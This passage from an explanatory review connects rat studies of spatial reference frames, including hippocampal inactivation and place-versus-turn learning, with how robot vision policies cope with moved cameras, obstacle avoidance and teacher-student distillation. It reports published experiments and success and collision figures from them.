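Kubík, Stuchlík and Fenton (2006), in *Evidence for Hippocampal Role in Place Avoidance Other Than Merely Memory Storage*, found that rats with one silenced hippocampus learned to avoid a shock zone on a still disc about as well as untreated rats, apart from more errors on the first day. Silencing both hippocampi impaired avoidance in rats that had already learned the task. The researchers then switched the injection to the other side in five rats, silencing the hippocampus that had worked during training. These rats still avoided the zone, which suggests that the memory of the dangerous place was stored somewhere other than the newly silenced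 hippocampus.

The rats with one working hippocampus walked less than untreated rats, and their paths were less straight. Kubík, Stuchlík and Fenton suggest that these rats may have learned to avoid shocks partly by moving less. That strategy works on a still disc, so two groups with similar numbers of errors may have learned different habits.

*Inactivating one hippocampus impairs avoidance of a stable room-defined place during dissociation* (2001) reports that silencing one hippocampus severely impaired rats' ability both to learn to avoid a place fixed in the room while on a turning disc and to recall it later. The same treatment didn't affect trained rats in the water maze, a standard test in which a rat has to swim to a hidden platform.

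Kelemen and Fenton injected a drug to silence one hippocampus in rats that had learned to avoid two zones, one fixed to the room and one fixed to the rotating disc they stood on. The rats then entered the room's zone 15.5 times on average but the disc's zone only 3.5 times. They still avoided the shock zone well when the disc was stationary. Kelemen and Fenton conclude that the hippocampus is needed to coordinate the two frames, beyond its role in memory and navigation. Earlier experiments with a single zone support this, because the same injection impaired avoidance only when room and disc cues conflicted, and not when the researchers stopped the disc, turned off the lights or covered the floor with water. The two-zone result is less conclusive by itself because it comes from four rats, and the room's zone may be harder to avoid, since the disc carries a rat into it but never into the disc's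 zone.

Recordings from 11 rats show how the hippocampus might keep the frames separate. About three-quarters of the place cells had a significant preference for one frame, split almost evenly between room and disc. Cells that fired at the same time tended to represent the same frame. When Kelemen and Fenton looked only at moments with a clear preference, about 80% of the pairs agreed. Together, the cells alternated between representing the room and the disc, usually staying with one for a couple of seconds or less, and they were more likely to represent the frame that mattered more at that moment. So the rats seem to have used both maps in turn, with no sign that they merged them.

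### Did the rat learn a place or a turn?

A plus-shaped maze can reveal which kind of rule an animal has learned. During training, a rat always starts in the south arm and finds food in the east arm, to its right. It could be learning "go to the east arm" (place learning) or "turn right" (response learning), since both lead to the food. The experimenter then starts the rat from the north arm. A rat that learned the place turns left into the east arm, while a rat that learned the turn goes right into the west arm.

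In 1996, Mark Packard and James McGaugh used this test to show that the answer depends on the amount of training. After about a week, most untreated rats went to the place. After another week, most made the turn. Before some of the tests, the researchers injected a local anaesthetic into the hippocampus or the caudate nucleus, an area involved in habits. In the early test, silencing the hippocampus removed the preference for the place, and silencing the caudate nucleus made no difference. In the later test, silencing the hippocampus made no difference, but rats with a silenced caudate nucleus went to the place again. The rats still remembered where the food was after a habit had taken control of their behaviour.

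The rats' success in training wouldn't have revealed this change, because "go east" and "turn right" worked equally well from the south arm. Similarly, a robot that always approaches a hatch from the same door could have a perfect record while following a rule that works only from that door. Experiments on rats can't show whether longer training makes a neural network more likely to end up with such a rule.

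Animals may also learn which side something appears on, even when the side doesn't matter. Sanderson, Rawlins and colleagues (2011), in *Hippocampal Lesions can Enhance Discrimination Learning Despite Normal Sensitivity to Interference From Incidental Information*, trained mice to find food by the covering on the floor of a maze arm. Each covering was always on the same side during training, but the mice didn't need this to find the food. They then varied the starting arm and the positions of the coverings separately. The mice had learned which side of their body each covering was on, but not where it was in the room. Mice without a working hippocampus learned the same thing. A policy that has only passed a hatch on its left could likewise treat "on the left" as part of what makes a hatch dangerous.

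Some results don't fit a simple division in which the hippocampus handles places and the caudate nucleus handles turns. In *Relative contributions of CA3 and medial entorhinal cortex to memory in rats*, lesions of the hippocampal network also impaired navigation towards a visible cue, which researchers had thought didn't involve the hippocampus. This may be because an area's role depends on the animal's earlier experience.

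The tasks also mix frames. *Challenges for identifying the neural mechanisms that support spatial navigation* (Wolbers and Wiener, 2014) points out that a rat in a plus maze can see the whole maze from the central junction, and a rat in a water maze can see all the landmarks from anywhere in the pool. The rat in the water maze can use those landmarks to locate the goal without first working out its own position. Many water-maze studies use a visible platform as the egocentric comparison, but swimming to a visible platform requires no spatial memory. If a lesion impairs only the hidden-platform version, this shows that the damaged area matters for spatial memory, but not which frame the memory uses.

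Kuruvilla and colleagues tried to separate the frames by changing only the direction a rat faced when it entered a box. Rats normally spend more time with an object that has appeared in a new place. In the egocentric version of the test, the rat always entered facing the same way, and in the allocentric version it faced a different way the second time. Five rats with lesions of the lateral entorhinal cortex, which is thought to be egocentric, did worse than eight control rats in both versions. The lesioned rats performed at chance in the egocentric version and above chance in the allocentric one, as expected if the area is mainly egocentric. But the gap between the two groups was larger in the allocentric version (about 2.0 standard deviations, compared with 1.3). With so few rats, neither comparison is precise.

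### A landmark that moved

LaChance and colleagues recorded from individual neurons while a landmark and the rest of the room gave conflicting information. Four rats learned to visit an unmarked 15-centimetre square in a box 120 centimetres wide. Each visit triggered a dispenser that scattered food randomly over the floor, so the food didn't mark the square. The only landmark inside the box was a large white card on the south wall. The rats approached the square from all directions, which suggests they had learned its location rather than a particular route.

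The researchers then moved the card to the east or west wall, or put a second card on the north wall, without moving the goal. A rat that located the goal by the card alone would have gone to the wrong quarter of the box. The rats mostly kept visiting the correct square. The only partial exception was when the card was moved to the west wall, close to the goal. The rats still entered the correct square more often than the equivalent squares in the other quarters, but they no longer spent significantly more time there than in one of those squares.

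In the medial entorhinal cortex and an adjoining area, the grid, border and head-direction cells kept their preferences relative to the room. But in the postrhinal cortex, where most spatial cells are egocentric, direction-sensitive cells followed the card. Their preferred directions rotated by 51° on average when the card moved one way and 63° when it moved the other. The cells varied enough for both averages to be consistent with the full 90°. With cards on two opposite walls, many of these cells responded to two opposite directions.

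However, the cells that most clearly followed the landmark combine a direction in the world with the sight of a landmark, so it is slightly loose to say that egocentric cells follow the landmark. Cells with purely egocentric tuning changed less, probably because most of them were tuned to the centre of the box, which doesn't move when someone moves a card. The division may be as much between what a rat currently sees and what it remembers about the room as between egocentric and allocentric frames.

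The researchers always put the rats into the box at the same wall, facing north, so the rats knew which way they were facing before they looked at the card. The robot that finds its boundary by a red post and a blue post has no such cue. To notice that someone had moved the posts, it would need a separate estimate of its position and a way to decide whether to trust that estimate or the posts.

The rats were working for food, as in most studies of spatial memory. Visiting the wrong square delayed them by only a few seconds, whereas a rat that makes a mistake on the turning disc gets a shock. The experiment therefore shows that rats can disregard a misleading landmark, but not how reliably they would do so to avoid harm.

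### Frames that emerge in a trained network

A rat's brain contains both kinds of representation before any experiment begins. In a 2022 paper in *PLOS Computational Biology*, Sandhiya Vijayabaskaran and Sen Cheng examined which kind develops in an artificial network trained to navigate by reinforcement learning. Their simulated agent had to either reach a goal at a fixed location in the room ("guidance") or go to a visible cue ("aiming"). Its available actions were allocentric, egocentric or both.

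When both kinds of action were available, the agent relied mainly on allocentric actions for guidance and on egocentric actions for aiming. It could learn either task with either kind of action, so its preference reflected which was easier. Network units that resembled place cells developed mostly in guidance with allocentric actions, while units that represented the cue's direction and distance from the agent developed in aiming with egocentric actions.

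Aiming depends on the same information as a body-relative rule, and guidance on the same information as a place-bound rule. The result therefore suggests that a robot's task and the commands it can give may influence how its network represents a hazard, even if the camera stays the same. However, Vijayabaskaran and Cheng measured navigation to goals, not avoidance of harm, and they didn't test whether a rule learned with one kind of representation still works under the other.

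The network could develop either representation only because its input contained enough information for both. The rats could avoid two places when the platform first turned because they had been able to see the room and feel the floor throughout training. If a designer gives a policy only body-relative positions, it can't do the same.

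## What happens to a trained robot policy when its camera moves?

A robot policy that relies on camera images can fail when the camera is moved, even if nothing else in the room changes. The effect varies by policy. In one comparison, similar camera changes left one policy almost unaffected but reduced another's success rate from 68% to 1%.

Most of these experiments count completed tasks, and only a few count collisions. A robot that stops short of the hatch has failed its task without causing a collision, so a lower success rate after a camera change doesn't necessarily mean the robot is less safe.

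### Why a small movement changes the whole picture

Suppose the robot's front camera is 30 centimetres above the floor, points straight ahead, and takes pictures 640 pixels wide with a 90° field of view. A point on the floor straight ahead then appears

v = f h / d

pixels below the middle of the picture, where h is the camera's height, d is the distance to the point, and f is the focal length in pixels, here 320. The edge of a hatch two metres away is 48 pixels below the middle. The table shows what happens to that edge when the camera changes, and how far away it would seem to a policy that judges distance by this cue alone.

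| Change to the camera | Pixels below the middle | Apparent distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 2.0 m |
| 10 cm lower | 32 | 3.0 m |
| Tilted down by 3° | 31 | 3.1 m |
| Lens with a 120° field of view | 28 | 3.5 m |
| 10 cm higher | 64 | 1.5 m |

Lowering the camera is more dangerous than raising it. If the camera is ten centimetres lower, a robot that learned to swerve two metres from the hatch doesn't swerve until it is 1.3 metres away. Raising the camera by the same amount makes the robot swerve earlier than it needs to, which wastes a little time.

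Lowering the camera moves the nearby floor by many pixels and a distant wall by very few, while tilting it moves both, so the network can't correct for the camera's movement by shifting the whole picture up or down. Even a plain sideways shift lowered the pixel-trained Atari agents' scores by 88%, and a real camera movement distorts the picture in more complicated ways.

This matters in sim-to-real transfer because a simulated camera is where the programmer put it, while a real camera's position depends on its bracket and the robot's posture. Tordjman--Levavasseur and Caron (2025), in *Collision avoidance from monocular vision trained with novel view synthesis*, trained a policy for a robot that balances on two wheels and so tilts as it drives. During training, they randomly varied the simulated camera's tilt, along with brightness, colour and noise. This prepares a policy for a tilting camera,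 but there is no reason to expect it to prepare the policy for a lower camera.

### Changing the view before or during a task

In *LIBERO-MAX*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested how three policies trained by other groups control simulated robot arms when the camera changes partway through a task. Two of the policies, X-VLA and π0.5, are vision-language-action models, which turn pictures and a written instruction into movements. The third, HiMem-WAM, is a world-action model, which links the choice of movements to predictions about the scene.

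Each policy attempted the same 1,000 cases in three conditions. In the first, the camera did not change. In the second, its position, horizontal angle and field of view changed before the policy received its first image. In the third, the same change happened when the gripper first came within 18 centimetres of a chosen object, usually well into the approach. Until then, the arm repeated exactly the movements it had made with the original view. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

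| Policy | Original view | Changed before the start | Changed mid-task |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 68.2 | 1.3 | 12.4 |
| π0.5 | 79.5 | 51.3 | 55.3 |
| HiMem-WAM | 72.5 | 68.8 | 72.6 |

The second condition tests whether a policy can work from the new view at all. X-VLA almost never could, and in 516 of its 987 failures the gripper never got within 18 centimetres of the object. Comparing the third condition with the first shows the effect of adding a camera change to an otherwise identical history. All three policies did better when the view changed mid-task than when they started with the new view, apparently because they had already made progress with the old one. This suggests that the interruption itself wasn't the main problem. But a policy whose view changes mid-task also spends less time with the new view and has fewer steps left, so the comparison is imperfect.

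Interruption does seem to cause some failures. In 84 cases across the three policies, the policy succeeded with the original view and with the new view from the start, but failed when the view changed mid-task. These policies plan several movements at a time, so they may carry out a few movements planned from the original view before they receive a new picture. This doesn't explain every failure, because in 13 of the 84 cases no such movements remained.

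Even camera changes a quarter of the original size reduced X-VLA's success rate to 36.0% when they came before the start and 51.7% when they came mid-task. Taking new pictures more often did not solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues varied how many movements X-VLA planned and carried out between pictures, using 800 cases that covered camera changes and seven other kinds of disruption. X-VLA completed 39.2% of the disrupted tasks with 16 movements between pictures and only 10.8% with two.

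None of these figures measures safety, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. An arm that never reached its object counts as a failure whether it hung motionless or swept a cup off the table. A late change in view makes it easier for the robot to finish its task because it is already close to the goal, but a late change might be worse for avoiding a hazard, since a robot already close to the hatch has less time to stop.

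### When the robot moves along with its camera

A camera on a robot's head also moves when someone parks the robot slightly differently. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *EgoDemoGen* that this is harder to handle than moving an outside camera. Moving an outside camera changes only the picture, while moving the robot also changes the frame of its actions, so the arm has to make different movements to reach the same cup. The invariance proof doesn't cover this case, because the robot has moved relative to the cup.

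Xu and colleagues demonstrated this by replaying recorded arm movements after moving a simulated robot's base. The original movements completed the task in 22.7% of attempts, while movements recalculated for the new base position completed it in 99.3%. No policy chose the movements, so the failures came entirely from the change of action frame.

Their method, EgoDemoGen, uses these recalculated movements to make new training examples. It divides each recording into stretches where the gripper handles an object and stretches where it moves freely. It keeps the handling movements in the same position relative to the object, and stretches or turns the free movements to connect them. A program then checks that the arm can physically make these movements, and a video model generates the pictures that the head camera would have taken.

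The researchers tested policies on seven simulated tasks and on five tasks with a real two-armed robot. In simulation, the new viewpoints were shifted by up to ten centimetres in each horizontal direction and rotated by up to 10°. "Reprojected pictures" in the table are the original pictures redrawn from the new position by a simpler method, which often left gaps. The figures are average success rates in per cent.

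| Training examples | Simulation: usual view | Simulation: new views | Real robot: usual view | Real robot: new views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual view only | 29.0 | 11.0 | 60.0 | 37.0 |
| With reprojected pictures | 44.7 | 20.4 | 64.0 | 47.0 |
| With EgoDemoGen | 53.6 | 27.9 | 76.0 | 60.0 |

The extra examples raised success everywhere, but the simulated policies still succeeded only about half as often when the robot moved. The recalculated movements contributed much of the improvement. When Xu and colleagues left out the recalculation on three of the simulated tasks, success from new views fell from 33.7% to 19.0%, while success from the usual view fell only from 68.0% to 61.3%.

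After moving the base, they also moved the camera separately, by up to another five centimetres and 10°. On the four tasks tested this way, policies trained on the usual view completed about 12% of attempts when only the base had moved and 8% when the camera had moved too. With EgoDemoGen, the figures were 30% and 23%. So moving the base caused most of the drop in success, at least for shifts of these sizes. The results don't include how often a misdirected arm hit something.

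### A camera that can steer its own view

In *SID*, Ma, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared a camera on a robot arm's wrist with a fixed external camera. Both cameras recorded the same 50 demonstrations simultaneously. The researchers trained two policies of the same design, one on each camera's images and depth measurements. The table gives the policies' success rates on a real robot, in per cent.

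| Task | Fixed camera | Wrist camera |
|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 46 | 88 |
| Hang up a roll of tape | 24 | 80 |
| Hang up a cup | 28 | 82 |
| Pour water | 16 | 76 |
| Put an object in a box | 30 | 82 |
| Put several objects in a box | 12 | 74 |
| Average | 26 | 80.3 |

Each policy used its own camera in both training and testing, so this experiment compares two viewpoints but doesn't test a switch between them. Unlike most comparisons of this kind, it controls for the demonstrations.

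Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to the wrist camera's ability to steer its view back towards familiar pictures. Before the policy takes over, a separate network called a motion field moves the arm. It estimates the object's position p and orientation relative to the wrist camera, and learns to reduce the distance to the nearest pose in the demonstrations:

d = √(‖(p − p_j)/σ_p‖² + (θ_j/σ_r)²)

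Here p_j is the object's position in demonstration pose j, θ_j is the angle between the current and demonstrated orientations, and σ_p and σ_r set how much position and angle count. The steps shrink as d gets smaller. Once the arm has arrived, the wrist camera's view of the cup is much the same as in the demonstrations, wherever the cup is on the table. Moving the arm can't change where the cup appears in the fixed camera's picture, so it is still in an unfamiliar place there.

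This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out others. The motion field used the wrist camera in both conditions, so the system as a whole suited that camera. The policy also commands movements relative to the gripper. With the wrist camera, its view and actions share a frame of reference, while with the fixed camera it has to infer the gripper's orientation from the image. The wrist camera also gets closer to the object, and the arm is less likely to block its view at the critical moment. Ma and colleagues note that the difference was largest in tasks that involved close work and in which the robot's body often blocked the view.

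One could separate these explanations by leaving every object exactly where it was in the demonstrations. The fixed camera's pictures would then be familiar too, and steering would give the wrist camera little advantage. If the fixed-camera policy still did much worse, the cause would have to be something else, such as the action frame or the blocked view.

Steering towards a familiar view isn't necessarily safe, either. The motion field has no model of obstacles, and Ma and colleagues report that the arm can hit shelf walls or table edges outside the wrist camera's view, even when it has located its target correctly.

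### New views and new obstacles

A policy can learn to handle new camera views without learning to avoid obstacles. In *One Demo is Worth a Thousand Trajectories*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm with a wrist camera to pick up a cup and put it on a plate. The 89 original demonstrations contained no obstacles. For one policy, the researchers added 7,245 generated demonstrations that started from different camera positions. For another, they added 5,000 in which the arm also had to go around generated obstacles.

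The extra views raised success by 55 percentage points when the arm started from unfamiliar positions, but they hardly helped when unfamiliar obstacles were in the way. With those obstacles, the original policy succeeded in 5% of attempts, the policy with extra views in 10%, and the policy with obstacle demonstrations in 100%. In ten harder layouts, only the policy with obstacle demonstrations succeeded, and it did so every time.

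Success meant that the cup ended up upright on the plate with its handle pointing the right way, so these figures aren't collision rates, but the gap is still too large to dismiss. Nothing in the original training of the policy with extra views required it to go around objects, and practice from other angles didn't add that requirement.

### When the obstacle leaves the picture

Tordjman--Levavasseur and Caron tested avoidance directly. A user holds the joystick fully forward, and the policy has to correct the command before the robot hits something. Stopping counts as a success, so any failure is unsafe. The policy receives the joystick command, the robot's speed and information from a single colour camera, with no memory of earlier images.

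They trained it in a photorealistic copy of their laboratory. At each step, the reward was

1 − ‖a‖₁

where ‖a‖₁ is the size of the correction, or −100 if the robot came within two centimetres of an obstacle. The policy therefore had a reason to correct as little as possible. Like Hao's ordinary reward, this one pays nothing for extra clearance. The trained policy sometimes tried to squeeze between obstacles, and the researchers acknowledge that a larger margin would have made it more cautious.

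For the main test, the researchers put a sofa in the middle of the real laboratory and drove the robot at it ten times from each of five positions. The training scene had included the sofa, but in a different place. The robot avoided the sofa in 90% of attempts from the first position, 60% from the second and third, 40% from the fourth and none from the fifth. The 50% average hides how much the results varied with the starting position.

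Most of the collisions happened because the robot turned just far enough to lose sight of the sofa, then drove on before its body was clear. Simple geometry shows how this can happen. Suppose the camera covers 35° to each side, and the robot is 40 centimetres wide. An obstacle straight ahead at distance d leaves the picture once the robot has turned by a little over 35°. If the robot then drives straight on, the obstacle passes its centre line at a distance of

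d sin 35°

This is 57 centimetres for an obstacle one metre away, which is plenty, but only 17 centimetres for one 30 centimetres away. That is less than half the robot's width, so the robot clips the obstacle. A wider lens, an earlier turn or a memory of hidden hazards would each help.

From the fifth position, the robot drove straight at the sofa and hardly corrected its course, although the sofa was in view at the start. A wider lens or a memory would not obviously have prevented this.

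The researchers also ran one test in both simulation and reality, with the same starting position and two obstacles that hadn't moved since the room was scanned. The robot cleared them in every simulated attempt and in 60% of the real ones. The real failures again happened when the obstacle left the camera's view too soon. The robot was therefore less safe after sim-to-real transfer, but the test doesn't show how much of the loss came from the images and how much from the way the real robot turned.

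Outside the laboratory, the robot drove through office corridors without collisions, although it had never trained in one. Outdoors, it would not drive into walls or parked cars, which is the right kind of failure if the user keeps directing it forward. But it kept driving towards bicycles and barred gates.

### Pushing the path away from obstacles

Another approach leaves the trained policy unchanged and corrects its path using estimated distances. *CARE* (Kim, Sim and colleagues, 2025) does this with NoMaD and ViNT, two pretrained models that steer a robot from camera images. CARE uses the same image as the model and works in four steps.

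1. A separate network estimates the distance to everything in the picture, and CARE turns the nearest points into a map seen from above.
2. Each obstacle point pushes on the planned path with a strength of 1/r³, where r is the distance between them. Halving the distance makes the push eight times as strong.
3. CARE finds the point on the path where the combined push is strongest and rotates the whole path accordingly, by at most 45°.
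4. If the new direction is more than 30° away from the robot's heading, the robot turns on the spot before it drives on. This reduces the risk of swinging into something outside the picture.

The rotation is a separate mechanism, so the avoidance it adds isn't a learned safety constraint. The rotation also isn't a full safety filter, because a 45° turn may not prevent a collision.

Kim and colleagues tested three wheeled robots in a 24-metre corridor with 15 boxes that were not in either model's training data. Each pairing of robot and model made ten runs with CARE and ten without. A run counted as an arrival if the robot reached the goal, even after a collision. The collision figures below for the RoboMaster with CARE are calculated from the reported reductions of 80–88%.

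| Robot and field of view | Model | Collisions per run: alone → with CARE | Arrivals: alone → with CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoBot, 170° | NoMaD | 0.7 → 0.0 | 50% → 90% |
| LoCoBot, 170° | ViNT | 0.4 → 0.0 | 50% → 80% |
| TurtleBot4, 89.5° | NoMaD | 0.7 → 0.3 | 20% → 50% |
| TurtleBot4, 89.5° | ViNT | 0.2 → 0.1 | 70% → 100% |
| RoboMaster, 120° | NoMaD | 0.8 → 0.1 | 30% → 80% |
| RoboMaster, 120° | ViNT | 1.0 → 0.2 | 50% → 80% |

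Across all 60 runs, collisions fell from 38 to seven. Paths were at most about 4% longer, and runs took at most 24% more time.

The researchers counted arrivals and collisions separately, which distinguishes task failures from safety failures. With CARE, the LoCoBot never hit anything but failed to arrive in three of its 20 runs. The TurtleBot4 with ViNT and CARE arrived every time but collided once on the way, a safety failure that its arrival rate alone doesn't show.

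The LoCoBot had the type of camera that the developers of NoMaD and ViNT had used. Without boxes in the corridor, both models completed all ten of their runs on it without a collision. With boxes, they had 11 collisions in 20 runs, so a familiar camera was not enough to keep the robot safe around unfamiliar objects. It also didn't guarantee the best result among the three robots, since ViNT had fewer collisions on the TurtleBot4 than on the LoCoBot.

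CARE helped most on the LoCoBot. In a small area with ten boxes, the LoCoBot with NoMaD drove an average of 2.0 metres before its first collision, and 21.7 metres with CARE added. The TurtleBot4 improved from 1.4 to 4.6 metres and the RoboMaster from 2.9 to 8.5. On the LoCoBot, CARE also prevented every collision with people who stepped into the robot's path. Without CARE, the robot hit someone in 28 of 30 such trials with NoMaD and in 27 with ViNT.

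Kim and colleagues attribute the remaining differences partly to camera position. The RoboMaster's camera is seven centimetres in front of the robot's centre. When the robot turns, the camera passes a box before the rest of the body does, and the robot can then hit the box with its side, much as the balancing robot did with the sofa. The TurtleBot4's camera is six centimetres behind the centre, which keeps the box in view for longer, but its narrow lens captures less to the sides. The robots also differed in width and in how well the network estimated distances from their images, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of camera position.

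CARE needed no retraining for a new camera, but the researchers had to tune its maximum range for each robot, along with an offset that accounts for the size of the body and the position of the camera. If someone moved the camera ten centimetres back and kept the old offset, CARE would place every obstacle ten centimetres too far from the robot's body. Unlike the behaviour a network learns in training, the offset is a single number that a technician can measure and correct.

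## Can a policy that sees the whole scene teach one that sees only its own view?

Connecting a trained policy directly to a new camera may not work, so engineers can instead use it to train a second policy for that camera. The second policy usually learns most of the first one's skill but less of its ability to avoid hazards. It can fail completely if the first policy relies on something the second can't observe.

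Researchers call this teacher-student training, or distillation. For the robot and the hatch, it would work as follows.

1. In a simulator, a teacher policy learns to cross the room. It receives privileged information that the real robot won't have, such as an overhead map or the exact position of the hatch.
2. The simulator also produces the pictures that the robot's front camera would take. A student policy receives only these.
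3. At each moment the student chooses an action, and training adjusts its network to bring that action closer to the teacher's.
4. The student runs on the real robot, without the teacher.

The student trains on the new view, so this isn't zero-shot transfer. In the basic version, it never receives a cost signal, so it avoids the hatch only to the extent that it imitates a teacher that does. The main attraction is speed. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports that, on simulated robots, copying a teacher converged faster than reinforcement learning without privileged information.

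### A driving policy that learned from a map

The best-known early example is *Learning by Cheating* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2019), in which two networks, a teacher and a student, learned to drive a simulated car. The teacher saw an overhead map of lanes, traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians, and learned by copying about four hours of driving by a hand-written autopilot. The student received pictures from one forward-facing camera, the car's speed and commands such as "turn left". Both networks chose points on the road for the car to steer towards.

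The map moved and turned with the car, which was always at the bottom centre, so teacher and student both worked in egocentric frames. They differed in viewpoint and coverage, and the student had to recognise pedestrians in a picture, whereas the teacher's map marked them. A fixed formula converted the points the student chose in the picture to positions on the road. The formula depends on the camera's position and lens, so moving the camera would put the points in the wrong places.

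A student that only copied the teacher on the autopilot's recorded drives completed 16% of the test routes. The student completed 64% when the teacher also corrected it on the student's own drives, 96% when the teacher instead gave its answer for all four possible commands at every recorded moment, and 100% with both changes. However, these routes had no traffic, and collisions didn't count as failures.

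Chen and colleagues also used a stricter test, NoCrash, in which a run fails if the car has a serious enough collision or runs out of time. The table gives the percentage of successful runs in a town where neither policy had trained.

| Traffic | Teacher, familiar weather | Student, familiar weather | Teacher, new weather | Student, new weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 70 |
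| Regular | 95 | 94 | 93 | 62 |
| Dense | 46 | 51 | 45 | 39 |

In familiar weather, the student did about as well as the teacher. In new weather, it failed 30% of runs even on empty roads, while the teacher, whose map doesn't show the weather, completed them all. The student had evidently learned to drive but couldn't always interpret images taken in unfamiliar weather.

These success rates don't distinguish crashes from timeouts. Chen and colleagues counted collisions and red-light violations per ten kilometres for the student and an earlier camera-based policy, and in most conditions the student had at most a tenth as many. They didn't report these counts for the teacher, so the results don't show how much of the teacher's caution the student kept.

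### When the teacher knows too much

Suppose the robot reaches a junction with two corridors, and an open hatch blocks one of them just round the corner. The hatch is equally often in the left and right corridors. The teacher receives the hatch's position and goes straight down the clear corridor. The student's camera gives the same picture from the junction in both cases, so the student can't tell where the hatch is, which is what the teacher's choice depends on.

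If p is the student's probability of going left, training on many such examples minimises

−½ log p − ½ log(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = ½. The student therefore picks a corridor at random and enters the blocked one half the time. More examples only bring p closer to ½. The robot could have edged forward and looked round each corner first, which would have been safe and cost a few seconds. But the teacher never needed to look, so the student had no example of looking to copy.

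Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call the resulting difference between teacher and student the imitation gap. They prove that a student that imitates perfectly learns the average of the teacher's behaviour over all the states that look the same to the student:

π_student(o) = average of π_teacher(s) over all states s that produce the observation o

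This average can be worse than always choosing the same corridor. If the hatch is on the left 70% of the time, a robot that always goes right enters the blocked corridor 30% of the time. The student goes right 70% of the time and left 30%, as the teacher did, but regardless of where the hatch is. It therefore enters the blocked corridor in 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of attempts. If the student instead outputs a steering angle, training minimises the squared error, and the hatch is equally often on each side, the student learns the average of "left" and "right" and drives into the wall between the corridors.

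*Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs* (Warrington, Lavington et al., 2020) demonstrates the problem with an agent that has to reach the far side of a frozen lake with a patch of weak ice. The agent loses 2 points for each move and 100 for stepping on the weak ice, and gains 20 for reaching the goal. The teacher knew where the weak ice was, crossed the lake safely and averaged 10.66 points. The student learned from the teacher to cross the lake, even though it couldn't see the weak ice. It averaged −26.6 points, roughly what it would score if it hit the weak ice on a third of its crossings. Both could have walked safely round the lake, which would have scored 4 points.

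Even a small difference between what the teacher and student can see may make the student learn poorly. Weihs and colleagues trained students to search a grid for a goal, and varied how far the teacher and student could see. Students did almost as well as possible when the teacher could see exactly as far as they could, but much worse when it could see even slightly further. The experiment measured how long the search took and included no hazards.

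### Limiting what the teacher sees

One remedy is to withhold from the teacher any information the student won't have. *EgoPush* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a small wheeled robot that pushes four boxes, one after another, into a cross around a fifth box, the anchor. The student has a depth camera on the robot and no map or position estimate. Separate software labels the objects in the camera's image.

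The teacher learned by reinforcement learning from points on the objects' surfaces, which the simulator supplied. An and colleagues removed all points outside a simulated field of view 70° wide and five metres deep. They also revealed where the current box should go only while the anchor was near the middle of that view. This encouraged the teacher to face the anchor as it pushed, so that the student's camera would capture what the student needed to copy the teacher. The table shows success rates in per cent over 1,024 simulated episodes.

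| What the teacher could observe | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 99.2 | 0.0 |
| Only its simulated field of view | 98.3 | 54.8 |
| The same, with the target shown only while it faced the anchor | 99.3 | 87.3 |

The teachers performed the task almost equally well and used the same rewards, network and training settings. The unrestricted teacher often pushed boxes while facing away from the anchor. Its student kept the relevant part of the scene in view less often than a robot pointing in random directions would have. Each result comes from a single training run, but the differences between the students are far too large to be chance variation between episodes.

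A second experiment in *EgoPush* tested a student that copied only the teacher's actions. The full version also learned to match how similar the pushed box, the anchor and the obstacles were to one another in the teacher's network. Without this extra training goal, success fell from 87.3% to 68.7%, and 74% of the failures were collisions, or about 23% of all episodes. Because a collision ends an episode, the full version can have had collisions in at most 12.7% of episodes, and its teacher in at most 0.7%. The student that only copied actions was therefore much worse at avoiding collisions, even though it learned from the restricted teacher.

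The student also worked on a real robot without further training. It succeeded in 41 of 60 trials, with any collision counted as a failure. In 16 of the 19 failures, the only fault was a box at the wrong angle, so at most three trials involved a collision.

Restricting the teacher by hand requires the designer to know in advance what the student will miss. Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, instead let the teacher observe everything and penalise it for actions that the student can't reproduce. Its reward becomes

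r(s, a) − D(π_teacher, π_student)

where D measures how far apart the two policies' choices are. They tested this in a maze where the student couldn't tell lava from a safe path. An ordinary teacher walked through the maze, and the student couldn't learn to follow. With the penalty, the teacher took a longer route around the maze, which the student copied easily. The method didn't work for box-pushing, though. When An and colleagues tried it with two penalty strengths, the students never succeeded.

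Warrington and colleagues adjust the teacher according to the reward its student earns. On the frozen lake, the resulting student took the safe way round.

### Correction, reward and memory

A student that copies recorded behaviour also has no examples of how to recover from its mistakes, because even a small one takes it into situations that the teacher never got into. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes a method called DAgger that addresses this. The student acts, the teacher labels each situation with what it would have done, and the student retrains on these labels together with the earlier ones. This correction raised the driving student's success from 16% to 64%.

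DAgger can't supply information missing from the student's view. At the junction, the teacher's correction is still "left" half the time and "right" the other half, and in the lava maze DAgger failed just as ordinary copying did. DAgger can help after a wrong turn, because once the hatch is in view, the teacher's correction is to turn back and the student's picture shows why. This only helps if the hatch comes into view while the robot still has room to stop.

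Another remedy is to let the student learn from reward wherever imitation can't work. Weihs and colleagues call their version ADVISOR. It trains an auxiliary policy by imitation alone and measures its distance d from the teacher in each state. Imitation then gets the weight

w = e^(−αd)

and reward gets 1 − w, where α is a number the designer chooses. At the junction, the teacher is certain and the auxiliary policy is split evenly, so d is log 2, or about 0.69. With α set to 5, imitation has a weight of only 3%, and the student learns almost entirely from reward. If the reward penalises the hatch enough, the student now has a reason to look first. When the hatch is in plain view, d is close to zero and the student goes back to copying.

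Weihs and colleagues tested this in a game with several doors. One door opened only with a code and always gave 1 point. Of the others, one gave 2 points and the rest took away 2, and their order changed every time. The teacher knew which door was best and opened it. Students that only imitated the teacher averaged −0.59 points, and ordinary reinforcement learning scored 0. ADVISOR, which combines imitation with reward, scored 1, the best possible average for an agent without the teacher's knowledge. *VLA-Stem* (2026) also combines them, to train a student whose teacher has learned to avoid moving obstacles.

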